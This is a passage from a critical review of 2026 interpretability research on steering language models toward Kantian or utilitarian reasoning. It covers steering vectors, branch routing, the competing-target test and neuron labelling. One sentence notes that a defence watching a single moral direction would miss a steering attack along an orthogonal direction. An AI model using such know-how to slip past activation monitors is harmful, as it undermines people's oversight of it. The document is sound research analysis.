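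| Framing | Correct verdict | Steering strength | Mean shift | Odds of "acceptable" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Permit | +60 | +2.03 | 7.6 |
| Rule | Prohibit | +60 | +2.88 | 18 |
| Consequence | Permit | −60 | −0.64 | 0.53 |
| Consequence | Prohibit | −60 | −1.38 | 0.25 |

At a strength of 40, steering along the direction moved answers more than twice as far as steering along either of two random vectors. But the opposite signs in the table are at least partly due to the design, because Shi steered the rule questions forwards and the consequence questions backwards. Shi also reports that forward steering makes "acceptable" more likely in all four cells, and suggests that training taught the model to associate rules with permission. If so, part of the effect of forward steering is to make the model more approving in general.

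Shi ran a fairer comparison by giving every question the same push at ten of Qwen's layers. Where the correct verdict was to permit, the push favoured consequence questions over rule questions at every layer, by 1.9 to 2.9 on the same scale. This is the best evidence that the direction affects the two framings differently, but the results conflict on how it affects rule questions. For those with a permissive answer, the ten-layer experiment gives a shift of −1.08 at layer 10, while the table gives +2.03 for what appears to be the same intervention.

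Shi relies most on the ten conflict pairs. Forward steering raised the number of correct answers to the rule versions from four to seven. The answers to the consequence versions didn't change, with eight still correct, even though their scores shifted by 2.61 on average. Shi argues that a general push towards approval would have changed answers in both groups. That doesn't follow, because a push can flip an uncertain answer and leave a confident one alone, and Shi notes that the model was already confident about the consequence versions. If "acceptable" is usually the right answer to the rule version, as in the doctor's case, a general push towards approval could produce this pattern. With only ten pairs, Shi's 95% interval for the steered accuracy also runs from 0.35 to 0.91, which includes the original 0.40.

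Shi also tested whether the two directions work independently by applying them in both orders. The order mattered less than it did for most random pairs of vectors. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, but the result was at the 8th percentile of 100 random pairs, which means about one random pair in twelve would do as well. The evidence is therefore much weaker than the p-value implies.

Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect on the model's judgments, so they are not necessary for those judgments. Shi attributes this to other parts of the network carrying the same information. More important for the study of moral voices, a model's position along the framing direction when the prompt was neutral did not predict whether it would reason from rules or from outcomes (correlation −0.06). The direction reflects how the question was framed, but there is no sign that it reflects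 how the model then reasons.

### Newly written questions

Most of the benchmark questions follow fixed templates, so their framing is easy to recognise from the words alone. Shi therefore compared the activation probe with classifiers that use only the text of the questions. Two learn which single words or short phrases are typical of each framing, and a third uses keywords Shi chose by hand. The 32 handwritten questions do not follow these templates.

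| Classifier | Benchmark questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 100% | 59.4% (19 of 32) |
| Single words | 100% | 50.0% (16 of 32) |
| Short phrases | 100% | 43.8% (14 of 32) |
| Keyword list | 87.9% | 75.0% (24 of 32) |

Random guessing would get at least 19 answers right about one time in five, so the probe's score of 19 is weak evidence that it works on new wording at all. It beat the single-word classifier by only three questions. The keyword list did much better, and guessing would match its score only about one time in 300. Shi explains that any question has to signal its framing somehow, so some keywords survive every rewrite. But the model had just processed those keywords too, and a probe that had learned the general distinction should have been able to benefit from them.

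The probe did better when Shi trained it on three sources and tested it on the fourth. It was at least 90% accurate on three of the four sources, but only 52% accurate, close to guessing, on the deontology part of ETHICS. There, the rule and consequence questions begin with the same kind of excuse and differ only at the end, so the probe failed where the usual verbal cues were weakest. Shi also acknowledges that the sources contain different proportions of the two framings, so a probe could partly succeed by recognising the source.

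Shi writes that a model whose activations separate the two conditions has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory". Shi uses the terms rule-based and consequence-based framing, rather than "deontological" and "utilitarian", because deontology and utilitarianism include commitments that the questions don't test, such as Kant's requirement that a principle hold for everyone or the utilitarian practice of adding up welfare across people.

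### Blocking one framework's pathway

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, claim they can control whether a model uses deontological or utilitarian reasoning. Their first method, convergent-divergent routing, alters how information flows from a layer's attention heads to its feed-forward network, whose thousands of units process each token separately. They look for layers where both frameworks use the same heads, but the heads pass their output to different units for each framework. If models have this structure, their moral reasoning would be partly shared between the frameworks and partly specific to each.

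To find the heads, they train two linear probes on each head's output, one to predict the answers in the deontology part of ETHICS and one to predict those in the utilitarianism part. They count a head as shared if both probes predict well enough, though probes trained on ETHICS also pick up the wording of its templates. To find the units, they compare each unit's input weights with the output vectors for the first tokens of "deontology" and "utilitarianism". The model multiplies these output vectors with its final activation to score each possible next token. They assign a unit to a framework if it matches that framework's word clearly better than the layer's average.

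To favour utilitarianism, the method recomputes the units that belong only to deontology as if the shared heads had contributed nothing. Those units still receive input from the other heads and from earlier layers, and every other unit works as before.

The published settings cast doubt on whether these "branch points" are special. A layer qualifies if it has at least one shared head and its two sets of units are not identical, and 25 of the 32 layers in Llama-2-7B meet this criterion. In that model, each framework's set contains about 30% of a layer's units, and about 10% of the units are in both sets. Two randomly chosen sets of that size would share about 9%. The sets for the two theories therefore overlap about as little as one would expect for two unrelated words, which is no evidence that the model branches between two ways of moral reasoning.

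The intervention has a strong effect. Yuan and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B-Chat, three small chat models from 2023 and 2024, using 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit that GPT-4o-mini had summarised. They prompted each model to give a verdict and then a one-sentence reason that starts with "From a" and names one of the two frameworks. The main score is the probability that the model names utilitarianism, divided by the combined probability that it names either framework.

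| Model | No intervention | Deontological branch closed | Utilitarian branch closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

Five of the six interventions moved the model in the intended direction. In the sixth, closing Vicuna's deontological branch lowered the utilitarian share by 20 points instead of raising it, though Yuan and colleagues describe this as a milder response.

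### Asking for a mixture

The second stage is meant to let a user ask for a mixture, such as 70% utilitarian and 30% deontological. It needs two directions per layer. Yuan and colleagues ran each model on a further 14,167 Reddit dilemmas, once with each branch closed, and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each answer. They then applied common spatial patterns, a technique from the analysis of brain recordings, which looks for directions along which one set of data varies much more than another. If S_U and S_D are the covariance matrices of the utilitarian and deontological activations, which record how the activations vary within each set, the technique finds the direction w that maximises

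(wᵀ S_U w) / (wᵀ S_D w)

This is the utilitarian direction, u. The deontological direction, d, minimises the same ratio. The method's advantage is that anything that varies equally in both sets doesn't affect the result. However, it first subtracts each set's average, which discards the difference between the two averages, and that difference is what most steering vectors consist of. Since w and −w give the same ratio, the calculation alone doesn't determine which end of u is utilitarian.

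The final step, called dual logit calibration, calculates how far to move each activation h. The two directions give it two scores, k(u·h) and k(d·h), where k is a scaling constant that equals 1 in the experiments. The softmax function turns these scores into shares by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. For the shares to equal the requested α_U and α_D, the deontological score has to exceed the utilitarian one by log(α_D/α_U). Many changes to h would achieve that, and the method picks the smallest. With a = d − u, it is

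Δh = a · [(1/k) log(α_D/α_U) − a·h] / ‖a‖²

The bracketed term is the gap between the score difference the user wants and the activation's current one. Only movement along the vector a changes the score difference, so the shortest step that closes the gap is along a.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with u = (1, 0), d = (0, 1) and h = (2, 1). The scores are 2 and 1, which gives shares of 73% utilitarian and 27% deontological. If a user asks for 25% utilitarian and 75% deontological, the deontological score must exceed the utilitarian score by log 3, or about 1.10. It is currently lower by 1, so the difference must change by 2.10. Here a = (−1, 1) and ‖a‖² = 2, which gives Δh = (−1.05, 1.05) and a new activation of (0.95, 2.05), whose scores differ by the required 1.10. This step has a length of 1.48, while raising the deontological score alone would take a step of 2.10.

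The formula guarantees the shares only for these internal scores, so experiments are needed to show whether the model's answers follow them. It also moves every activation to the same position along a, whatever the dilemma. If the model used that position to represent whether a case depended on a broken promise or on someone's suffering, the update would erase that information.

Yuan and colleagues requested eleven mixtures, from 0% to 100% utilitarian in ten-point steps, and compared each request with the average utilitarian share in the model's answers. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, calculated from their published deviations.

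| Method | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the two weights in the prompt | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| Steering the most predictive attention heads | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Steering one layer, with directions from explicit prompts | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Dual logit calibration at the branch points | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The method clearly outperforms the prompt, but this comparison makes the prompt look worse than it should. For requests of 100% of one framework, the prompt came within 0.1 points of the target in both models, much closer than closing a branch did. Its errors come from requests for a mixture of frameworks. When asked for 70% utilitarian reasoning, Llama named utilitarianism 91% of the time. But the prompt also included an instruction to settle close cases in favour of the framework with the higher weight, so the 91% may reflect a sensible way of following that instruction.

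The two steering baselines also use the calibration formula, so they differ from the full method in where they steer and how they find the directions. How the directions are found has a large effect. Yuan and colleagues kept the branch points but took the directions from prompts that asked for each framework by name, and Llama was still 81% utilitarian when the target was 20%. Persona vectors also rely on explicit prompts, so that method may work poorly for ethical theories.

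The good results in the table are less uniform than they look. Vicuna did not distinguish requests above 50% from those below it until Yuan and colleagues also closed one of its branches, so its result depends on that change as well as on the adjustable setting. Yi had an average error of 8.6 points and gave 70% when 50% was requested. For all of these models, each answer appeals to only one framework, and a setting of 70% means that the model names utilitarianism with an average probability of 70%.

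Steering reduced general ability only slightly at most settings. Yuan and colleagues tested arithmetic word problems, trivia, and translation between French and English, and saw noticeable drops only in Vicuna and Yi as the requested utilitarian share approached zero. GPT-4o rated the steered answers between 4.1 and 4.9 out of 5 for coherence. Steering also slowed the models, from 2.3 to 3.6 milliseconds per token in Llama.

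### The name of a framework and its rival

The score measures which ethical framework the model names, and the method chose which units to block by how well they matched those same names. Blocking the units most sensitive to "deontology" could make the model less likely to write that word without changing how it reasons. The model also gives its verdict before its reason, and neither of the study's two scores takes the verdict into account, so a steered model could reach the same verdict as before and attach a different label to it.

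In the first of two further checks that go beyond the framework's name, people read 100 answers per model and judged whether the reason given fitted the framework named. It did in 81% of cases for Llama and 85% for Vicuna. This is only modest support, because a model that has just written "From a utilitarian perspective" will tend to continue with utilitarian reasoning, whatever led it to write "utilitarian". Yuan and colleagues also give no comparable figure for unsteered answers.

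The second check is more convincing. The prompt, which named neither theory, had Llama choose between never violating rights or duties (option A) and maximising overall welfare even at the expense of a right (option B). Its choices stayed within ten points of the requested mixture at every setting. But the check repeated one question 495 times, always with the deontological option as A. Xu and colleagues found that steering can act on the labels alone, so the experiment should be repeated with the letters swapped.

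*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* objects that both studies leave open whether the effect is specific to the framework they name or comes from something its rival shares. An answer can become more principled in general, talking more about both duties and welfare. The score in *Where Paths Split* would hide such a change because its two shares always add up to 100%. Shi measures only how acceptable the model rates an act, so a shift in that number can't show which kind of reason produced it. To find out, a researcher would have to score every answer separately for rule-based and outcome-based reasoning, then compare the two frameworks' vectors on both scores.

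## Exchanging one framework's vector for another's

Researchers usually compare a steering vector with a random vector of the same length. If the steering vector has a larger effect, the result is more than noise, but a Kantian vector could have a larger effect just by making the model's answers more moralistic in general. Substituting a utilitarian vector made by the same method tests for this. If it makes answers as Kantian as the Kantian vector does, neither vector controls the model's use of the theory it is named after.

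Two research projects swapped the vectors for rival ethical theories in 2026, and both found that the vectors can largely replace each other even though they are not identical.

### Why a random vector is a weak control

In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Weilun Xu and Zipeng Sun attribute the problem to the instructions used to make the vectors. The persona-vector method subtracts activations under a neutral instruction from activations under a Kantian one. The Kantian instruction adds both a request to use an ethical framework and the choice of Kant's in particular. The resulting vector contains both, so it may push the model towards ethical reasoning of any kind.

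Suppose that adding any ethical framework's vector, including the utilitarian one, raises an answer's Kantian score by 0.20, that the Kantian vector adds another 0.02, and that a random vector changes nothing. The Kantian vector then raises the score by 0.22 more than the random vector, which looks like a success. But it raises the score by only 0.02 more than the utilitarian vector, and only that difference is specific to Kant.

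This subtraction is exact only if both vectors have the same general effect. If the Kantian vector is stronger overall, it will look too specific on the Kantian score, and the utilitarian vector will look too unspecific on the utilitarian score. Xu and Sun therefore average the two results. Let λ be the strength of each vector's general effect, γ the sensitivity of each score to that effect, and β the effect that belongs to one theory alone. The average is then

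(β_K + β_U)/2 + (λ_K − λ_U)(γ_K − γ_U)/2

The second term is the error, which is small unless the vectors differ in strength and the scores also differ in sensitivity. If each difference is 0.2, the error is 0.02.

### A shared endorsement subspace

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* covers 13 open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and six moral systems. Each system has its own direction, but all the directions lie in a small region of activation space that carries the moral signal the model uses. The paper calls this region an endorsement subspace, meaning that it relates to approval. When the researchers replaced one system's direction with another's, the replacement had much of the same effect, though it worked better for some targets than for others. These findings match the shared subspace hypothesis almost exactly.

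Distinct directions can still be interchangeable. Suppose, for example, that the later layers respond only to movement along one line. Two directions at 30 degrees on either side of that line are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so a probe could easily tell them apart. A step of length 1 along either one moves the activation 0.87 along the line, so the later layers respond equally to both. If one direction were at a larger angle to the line than the other, it would be a weaker substitute. The real subspace has several dimensions, so its effects can be more varied than this.

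The subspace already exists in base models. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample conversations, reshapes it, and later training on people's preferences affects it less. The OLMo-3 measurements described earlier fit this account, since the first stage of tuning rotated that model's general moral directions and later stages left them in place.

Steering within the subspace changed what the model endorsed about as often as it changed which framework the model emphasised, and the model's answers continued to draw on several frameworks. A changed verdict therefore doesn't show that the model has switched theories. The paper also warns that a defence that watches a single moral direction would miss an attack along another direction in the same subspace, at right angles to the first.

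Xu and Sun cite *Ethical Frameworks in LLMs Route Through a Shared Endorsement Subspace*, a workshop paper by Weilun Xu, Alexander Rusnak and Frédéric Kaplan from the same 2026 machine learning conference, ICML. The workshop paper describes the same result in eleven models and six moral systems. The two papers are probably versions of one study, though no source confirms this, so counting them as independent evidence would be a mistake. Weilun Xu also led the probing study by Xu and colleagues, so much of the research on this question comes from one small group.

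### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun formalized the exchange as a procedure they call the competing-target test. They applied it to Kantian deontology and to act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the welfare it produces. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. The situations came from MoReBench, a set of expert-written dilemmas, and MoralChoice, whose scenarios each offer two actions. They built the vectors from 64 situations, used four to settle the details of the method, and used 32 others for testing. Most experiments used only eight of those 32.

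The neutral instruction asks for a decision and a short explanation. A "named" instruction asks for the same thing under Kantian or utilitarian ethics, and a "defined" instruction adds a definition of the theory. The instruction comes before the situation in half of the prompts and after it in the rest. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the last token's activation at layer 20 of 32 under the neutral and the defined instruction, and took the difference. They turned these differences into unit vectors in three ways: averaging them, finding their leading principal direction, and training a classifier. This gave 48 vectors per model across the different sources, samples and placements.

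To steer the model, they gave it the neutral instruction and added α times a vector at layer 20, at the last prompt token and at every generated token. The positive values of α were 1.5 and 3.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, then scored every answer for both theories. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation, and using that application to support the conclusion. The score Y is the sum divided by six, so it ranges from 0 to 1. An answer that only mentions a theory's name gets no credit for applying it. An answer that applies both theories can score highly on both, which the main score in *Where Paths Split* doesn't allow.

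The specificity of the Kantian vector is the difference that exchanging it makes to the Kantian score:

specificity(Kant) = Y_K(Kantian vector) − Y_K(utilitarian vector)

The utilitarian vector has a matching formula, and the test reports the average of the two results. This average is 0 if the vectors have the same effect, and 1 if each vector gives its own theory the maximum score and the other theory zero.

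In one test situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose to follow the policy. Its answer mentioned honesty, due process and the risk of harming an innocent student, and scored 0.83 for both Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. When the researchers asked for Kantian ethics by name, the decision stayed the same, but the reasons became universal law and respect for persons, and the scores changed to 1.00 for Kantian ethics and 0.00 for utilitarianism. Steering with either the Kantian or the utilitarian vector left both scores at 0.83 and changed only the wording of the last two sentences.

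Prompting is the test's positive control, a method that should separate the theories if the scoring works. In the cheating case, the instruction raised the Kantian score by 0.17 and lowered the utilitarian score by 0.83, so its main effect was to remove utilitarian reasons. An answer that applied Kant's standard perfectly but also mentioned the harm to the student would look much less Kantian on this measure. Comparing prompting with steering therefore partly measures how well each method excludes the other theory's reasons.

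An ordinary significance test can't show that two vectors are interchangeable, because a small or noisy experiment also fails to find a difference. Xu and Sun instead chose the smallest difference they would consider useful before they scored any of the test answers. They set it at 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point out of six. A pair of vectors counts as below this margin if the upper 95% bound on its average specificity is less than 1/12 and a second test, which reverses the signs of the results for individual situations, gives the same result.

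### Prompts separate the theories, vectors hardly do

The table shows results across all 32 test situations for vectors made by averaging and applied at a strength of 3. The prompting results use the same scale and come from exchanging one theory's instruction for the other's.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, theory named | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Prompting, theory defined | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
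| Steering vectors | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Upper bound for the vectors | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Pairs with identical answers | 5% | 8% | 33% |

The other two ways of making the vectors gave the same result on the first eight situations. All six combinations of method and strength fell below the margin in every model.

Three configurations would have passed a more common test on the four situations used to finalize the method. They raised their own theory's score by 0.09 or 0.10 over the unsteered answers and did better than random vectors. On the first eight test situations, the same configurations lowered that score by 0.02 to 0.07.

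The scores are less reliable than the small intervals suggest. The researchers had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, score a subset of the answers. Its utilitarian scores correlated with the first evaluator's at 0.43 to 0.68, but its Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34 and were 0.26 to 0.39 lower on average. In OLMo and Qwen, the vectors raised the utilitarian score according to one evaluator and lowered it according to the other. Exchanging the vectors made almost no difference to either evaluator's scores, which is the result the test depends on. But no human judges checked the scores, so how Kantian the answers were remains fairly uncertain.

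Counting identical answers checks specificity without an evaluator. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each combination of prompt and vector produced exactly one answer. When the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produce identical answers, any consistent scoring method must give that pair a specificity of zero. At a strength of 1.5, this happened for 20% of pairs in Llama, 19% in OLMo and 59% in Qwen. The Kantian and utilitarian instructions never produced identical answers.

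This check is sound but limited. If a share π of the pairs is identical, the average size of the specificity is at most 1 − π, so with 5% identical pairs it could still be as high as 0.95. In about two thirds of Qwen's identical pairs, neither vector had changed the unsteered answer.

That result points to a bigger weakness in the main experiment, which is that its vectors were too short. At a strength of 3, the added vector was 20% as long as the activation in Llama, 11% in OLMo and 5% in Qwen. It was between a sixth and a half as long as the change that the instruction makes at that point. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the total change in the two scores was below 1/12. Two vectors that hardly change an answer will be interchangeable whatever they represent, so the geometry and the experiments with longer vectors are more informative.

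### What the vectors have in common

The average cosine between a Kantian vector and the matching utilitarian one is 0.90 in Llama, 0.85 in OLMo and 0.90 in Qwen, or about 0.88 overall. The Kantian vector equals s + d and the utilitarian vector equals s − d, where s is the shared component and d the specific one. The shared component makes up (1 + c)/2 of the squared length, where c is the cosine, so at 0.88 the squared length is 94% shared and 6% specific. The specific part ranges from 5 to 8% across the three models. At 6%, d is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, since √0.06 is about 0.24. If effects grow in proportion to strength, a step along the Kantian vector should therefore separate the theories about a quarter as well as an equally long step along d.

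The baseline for that 94% is at least 50%, and perhaps 75%, because both vectors subtract the same neutral activations. To check how much of the overlap comes from the added text, Xu and Sun also added a paragraph of the same length as the definitions, but with no moral content, to the neutral instruction and computed a vector from the change. Its cosine with the framework vectors was below 0.55, so a longer prompt explains only some of the overlap.

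The position of the instruction affected the vectors more than the theory in it did. When one Kantian vector came from prompts with the instruction before the situation and another from prompts with the instruction after it, their average cosine was 0.72 in Llama, 0.70 in OLMo and 0.84 in Qwen. In all three models, a Kantian and a utilitarian vector with the same placement had a higher cosine. The difference between the theories was still larger than chance would explain. It accounted for about 4 to 6% of the squared length across all the averaged vectors, compared with at most about 0.2% in nearly all trials where the researchers shuffled the Kantian and utilitarian labels.

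Xu and Sun consider that the shared part might be genuine ethical common ground, citing Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* for the idea that the best versions of several moral theories may share a general ethical justification. But they favour the plainer explanation that it represents a request to apply some framework. Its direction is closer to the effect of a generic instruction to use an unspecified ethical framework than to the effect of the extra paragraph. The vectors for virtue ethics and two contract theories, which derive morality from agreements between people, also contain it. At every layer, the shared part has at least six times the squared length of the part that distinguishes Kant from utilitarianism.

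The part shared by the ethical vectors doesn't seem to be specific to ethics. The researchers also asked the models to take an economic or a legal perspective, and the part those two vectors share had a cosine of about 0.7 with this shared ethical part. For an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, the cosine was only 0.2 to 0.4. So the vector for "reason like a Kantian" may consist mostly of something like "analyse this from a particular standpoint".

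Adding the shared part alone unexpectedly made answers more Kantian relative to utilitarian in all three models, by a seventh to a third as much as prompting did. Random vectors of the same length shifted answers in the same direction, by about a tenth as much as prompting, because they lowered the utilitarian score and left the Kantian one unchanged. The shared part's effect was clearly larger than that of the random vectors only in OLMo. Researchers who tested a Kantian vector without its utilitarian counterpart could easily have mistaken this shift for Kantian reasoning.

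### Longer vectors and other places to add them

In another experiment on eight situations, Xu and Sun used vectors at their natural length (the size of the average change the instruction makes at layer 20) and at twice that length. To check that a vector can pass the test at all, they built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way.

| Average specificity | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
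|---|---|---|---|
| Theories, natural length | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Theories, twice that length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tones, natural length | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tones, twice that length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Tones, prompting | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

At twice their natural length, the tone vectors passed the test in every model under both evaluators and produced 25 to 40% of the effect of prompting, so the method can detect a vector that works. The tone vectors also had much lower cosines with each other, from 0.2 to 0.5, which leaves 25 to 40% of each vector specific to its tone.

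At these lengths, it is too strong to call the theories' vectors interchangeable. At twice the natural length, the test could not show that the difference between the pair was below the margin in Llama or Qwen, and in OLMo the difference exceeded it. OLMo's two vectors differed only in degree, since both lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian one lowered it further. The answers in Llama and OLMo had also become noticeably less coherent or less accurate about the situation. The experiment does establish that the vectors separate the theories at most about a sixth as much as a prompt does.

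If the shared request is the problem, subtracting the utilitarian activations directly from the Kantian ones removes it. The resulting vector points along d. At its natural length, it recovered about a tenth of prompting's effect, no more than a random vector as long as the framework vectors. At higher doses, it recovered between a quarter and four tenths while the answers stayed acceptable, compared with at most an eighth for a random vector of similar length. Doubling the dose again brought Llama and Qwen to just under half of prompting's effect but damaged their answers, and it made OLMo generate text until it hit the length limit.

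These figures are consistent with the geometry. At four times its natural length, the vector along d is about as long as a framework vector at twice its own, and it recovered 19 to 43% of prompting's effect, depending on the model. A quarter of that is 5 to 11%, and the framework pairs in the table reached roughly 5 to 16%. This makes it plausible that the framework vectors fail mainly because so little of their length lies along d. According to the second evaluator, however, pushing towards Kant along this axis had no effect or the opposite effect in Llama and OLMo.

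Xu and Sun also tried earlier and later layers to see whether the intervention worked better there. One setting, layer 26 in Llama, just reached the margin at 0.09, but none of the neighbouring layers they tested did. Adding framework vectors at three layers together worked like adding a larger vector at one layer.

Their most revealing experiment replaced the last prompt token's activation at every layer with the activation that token has under a Kantian or utilitarian instruction. The model's prediction for the next token was therefore exactly what it would have been with the instruction. The researchers decided beforehand that if the replacement produced at least half of prompting's effect on the answers, they would conclude that earlier edits had failed because they changed too few layers, and if it produced a tenth or less, because they changed too few tokens. It produced a tenth at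 most, and the Kantian and utilitarian replacements often led to the same text.

This is unsurprising given how transformers work. When a model generates a token, its attention heads can attend to the activations of every earlier token, including those of the instruction. Changing only the last prompt token leaves no Kantian instruction for later tokens to attend to. The exact match on the next token also means little, because the answers printed in the paper all begin with "Decision", whatever the instruction.

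To work as well as a prompt, an edit may therefore have to supply activations at several positions. Xu and Sun point to prefix tuning, which trains a set of activations that later tokens can attend to as if they were extra text before the prompt. They didn't test it or any other trained edit. They also used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models might encode the choice of theory more compactly.

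### Why other studies found separate control

Shi's vector changed verdicts, and the method of Yuan and colleagues controlled which theory an answer named. Both findings seem to conflict with these results, but the three studies did quite different things.

| | Contrast behind the vector | Where it acts | Size of the edit | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi | Rule questions and outcome questions | One layer, last prompt token | 9–14% of the activation's length | Odds of "acceptable" |
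| Yuan and colleagues | Answers with one theory's branch closed and answers with the other's closed | Every branch-point layer, every generated token | Whatever the requested mixture requires | Which theory the answer names |
| Xu and Sun, main test | A theory's instruction and a neutral one | One layer, last prompt token and every generated token | 5–20% of the activation's length | How well the answer applies each theory |

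Steering strength explains little of the difference from Shi's result, because the two edits were similar in size. The contrast used to build the vector and the outcome measured explain more. Shi's vector came from comparing two kinds of moral question, so it doesn't encode a request to start using a framework. Steering with it changed how acceptable the model rated an act, which the competing-target test doesn't measure. If steering changes endorsement as readily as it changes the emphasis on a framework, verdicts could change a lot while the kind of reasons the model gives hardly changes.

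Yuan and colleagues compared one theory directly with the other, and they intervened much more heavily, at 25 of Llama-2's 32 layers. Their prompt also told the model to give a reason that names one of the two theories, so steering only had to change which of the two words the model chose. In the competing-target test, the steered model had a neutral prompt, so the vector had to make it both apply a framework and choose which one.

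Xu and Sun count their result for the vector along d as evidence about this kind of moral steering, since that vector also comes from a contrast between theories. But they found it by subtracting averages, while Yuan's team used a technique that discards averages and looks for differences in variation. Xu and Sun also added their vector at a single layer and closed no branches. Their experiment is a reason to doubt that directions between theories are powerful in general, but it doesn't retest the method in *Where Paths Split*. One could settle the matter by running that method with a prompt that asks for an unspecified ethical framework and scoring every answer for both theories.

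Probing studies test whether the activations contain information about the ethical theories at all. Xu and colleagues found that when their deontology and utilitarianism probes disagreed about a scenario, the model's answers tended to be less certain. This could be because a small theory-specific signal influences the model's behaviour, but they caution that hard scenarios might cause both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

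In both the endorsement study and the competing-target test, rival vectors can replace each other, though seemingly for different reasons. Xu and Sun describe the directions in the workshop paper as contrasts between frameworks. Subtracting one framework from another removes the request to apply some framework, so those directions must overlap for another reason, which the researchers identify as approval. A vector that removes the request, such as the one along d, may therefore still change how much the model approves of an act as well as the theory it uses to judge it.

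## Changing the role, wording or culture in the prompt

Prompts separated Kantian from utilitarian reasoning far better than steering vectors did, so another way to study personas and ethical frameworks is to vary the prompt and record what changes inside the model, or at least in its answers. It is hard to change only one thing, though. Telling the model that it is a doctor also brings in medical vocabulary, hospital rules and patients, and any of these could change the answer.

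### Neurons that respond to trolley problems

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 54 moral prompts and listed the neurons (single units in the model's feed-forward networks) that were unusually active while it read and answered each one. They used Transluce, a platform on which a language model describes each neuron from the texts that activate it most. They counted a neuron as ethics-labelled if its description contained a word from a list that includes "moral", "duty", "fair" and "safety", except for 88 neurons whose descriptions used such words in another sense.

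Thirty-one of the prompts were versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Fifteen of these changed the means of diverting it, from a lever to a laser sensor, a bribe or a military order. The other 16 kept the lever and changed who was on the tracks, for example by putting a sibling on one track and five strangers on the other. The remaining prompts were six role-play scenarios and a mix of dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics.

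The lists rank neurons by how far each one's activation exceeds its usual extremes. The last column shows the ranking after the researchers removed the ethics label from one neuron.

| Prompts | Ethics-labelled share of the list | Median rank of the first ethics-labelled neuron | The same, with one neuron relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (17) | 5.1% | 9 | 9 |
| Role-play (6) | 5.7% | 9 | 9 |
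| Trolley, different means (15) | 5.3% | 3 | 6 |
| Trolley, different people (16) | 5.3% | 3 | 7 |

The relabelled neuron ranked in the top ten for every trolley prompt, and its description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and choices about saving people. Without it, the share of ethics-labelled neurons in those top tens fell from about 20% to about 10%, roughly the level in the other prompts. The trolley problem is a standard example in discussions of utilitarianism, so the model may simply have a neuron for this kind of puzzle.

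The steady 5% is also hard to interpret because Dasdan and colleagues didn't run the same count on prompts with no moral content. With a word list this broad, a prompt about a recipe might produce a similar figure. The role-play prompts can't isolate the effect of a role either, because the story changes along with the role. The highest-ranked ethics-labelled neuron was 2nd for a spaceship captain considering cannibalism and 37th for a surgeon who could implant false memories in a dying child.

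### Frame-conditioned moral computation

The other neurons that most often rank highly in the trolley prompts mainly respond to names, formatting and other surface features of text, but a few match the setting of the prompt. A neuron described as "Override" ranked near the top when the trolley ran on software, and one described as "junction" did when the trolley had a laser sensor. When the people on the tracks were sports fans, the largest group of related neurons concerned sports.

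Based on such matches, Dasdan and colleagues hypothesize that the wording of a prompt selects which family of features dominates, and that the model then produces its answer within that frame. They call this frame-conditioned moral computation. They also list four alternative explanations. Neurons may rank highly only because the words they respond to are in the prompt. Medical or legal knowledge may be a proper part of judging a medical or legal dilemma. The model may just be comparing five deaths with one. Or its training may have made it cautious about choosing between social groups.

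The data do little to distinguish between these explanations. Changing the means of diverting the trolley reordered the eight highest-ranked neurons more than changing the people did, as the hypothesis predicts. The average distance from the original lever prompt was 262 for the means and 233 for the people. But all the prompts that changed the people kept the lever, so overlap in wording would produce the same result.

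Moral vocabulary alone doesn't put ethics-labelled neurons near the top of the list. When the prompt asked the model to rank the moral foundations, the first such neuron was in 78th place. The researchers conjecture that these neurons rank highly when the prompt poses a concrete choice about harming someone. Their data include exceptions. A question about America's role in the world had an ethics-labelled neuron in 2nd place, and the Prisoner's Dilemma had none before 13th. The lists also combine activity from the prompt and the answer, so a highly ranked neuron may reflect moral language that the model wrote itself.

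The model's verdicts varied more when the prompts changed the people involved than when they changed the means. It recommended diverting the trolley in 11 of the 15 prompts with different means, but in only 8 of the 16 with different people. In 11 of the 31 cases it gave no clear recommendation, and in one it chose to let five wealthy people die and spare one homeless person. These figures come from a single answer per prompt. The researchers also collected the answers and the neuron lists in separate runs, so they can't connect a verdict to the neurons behind it.

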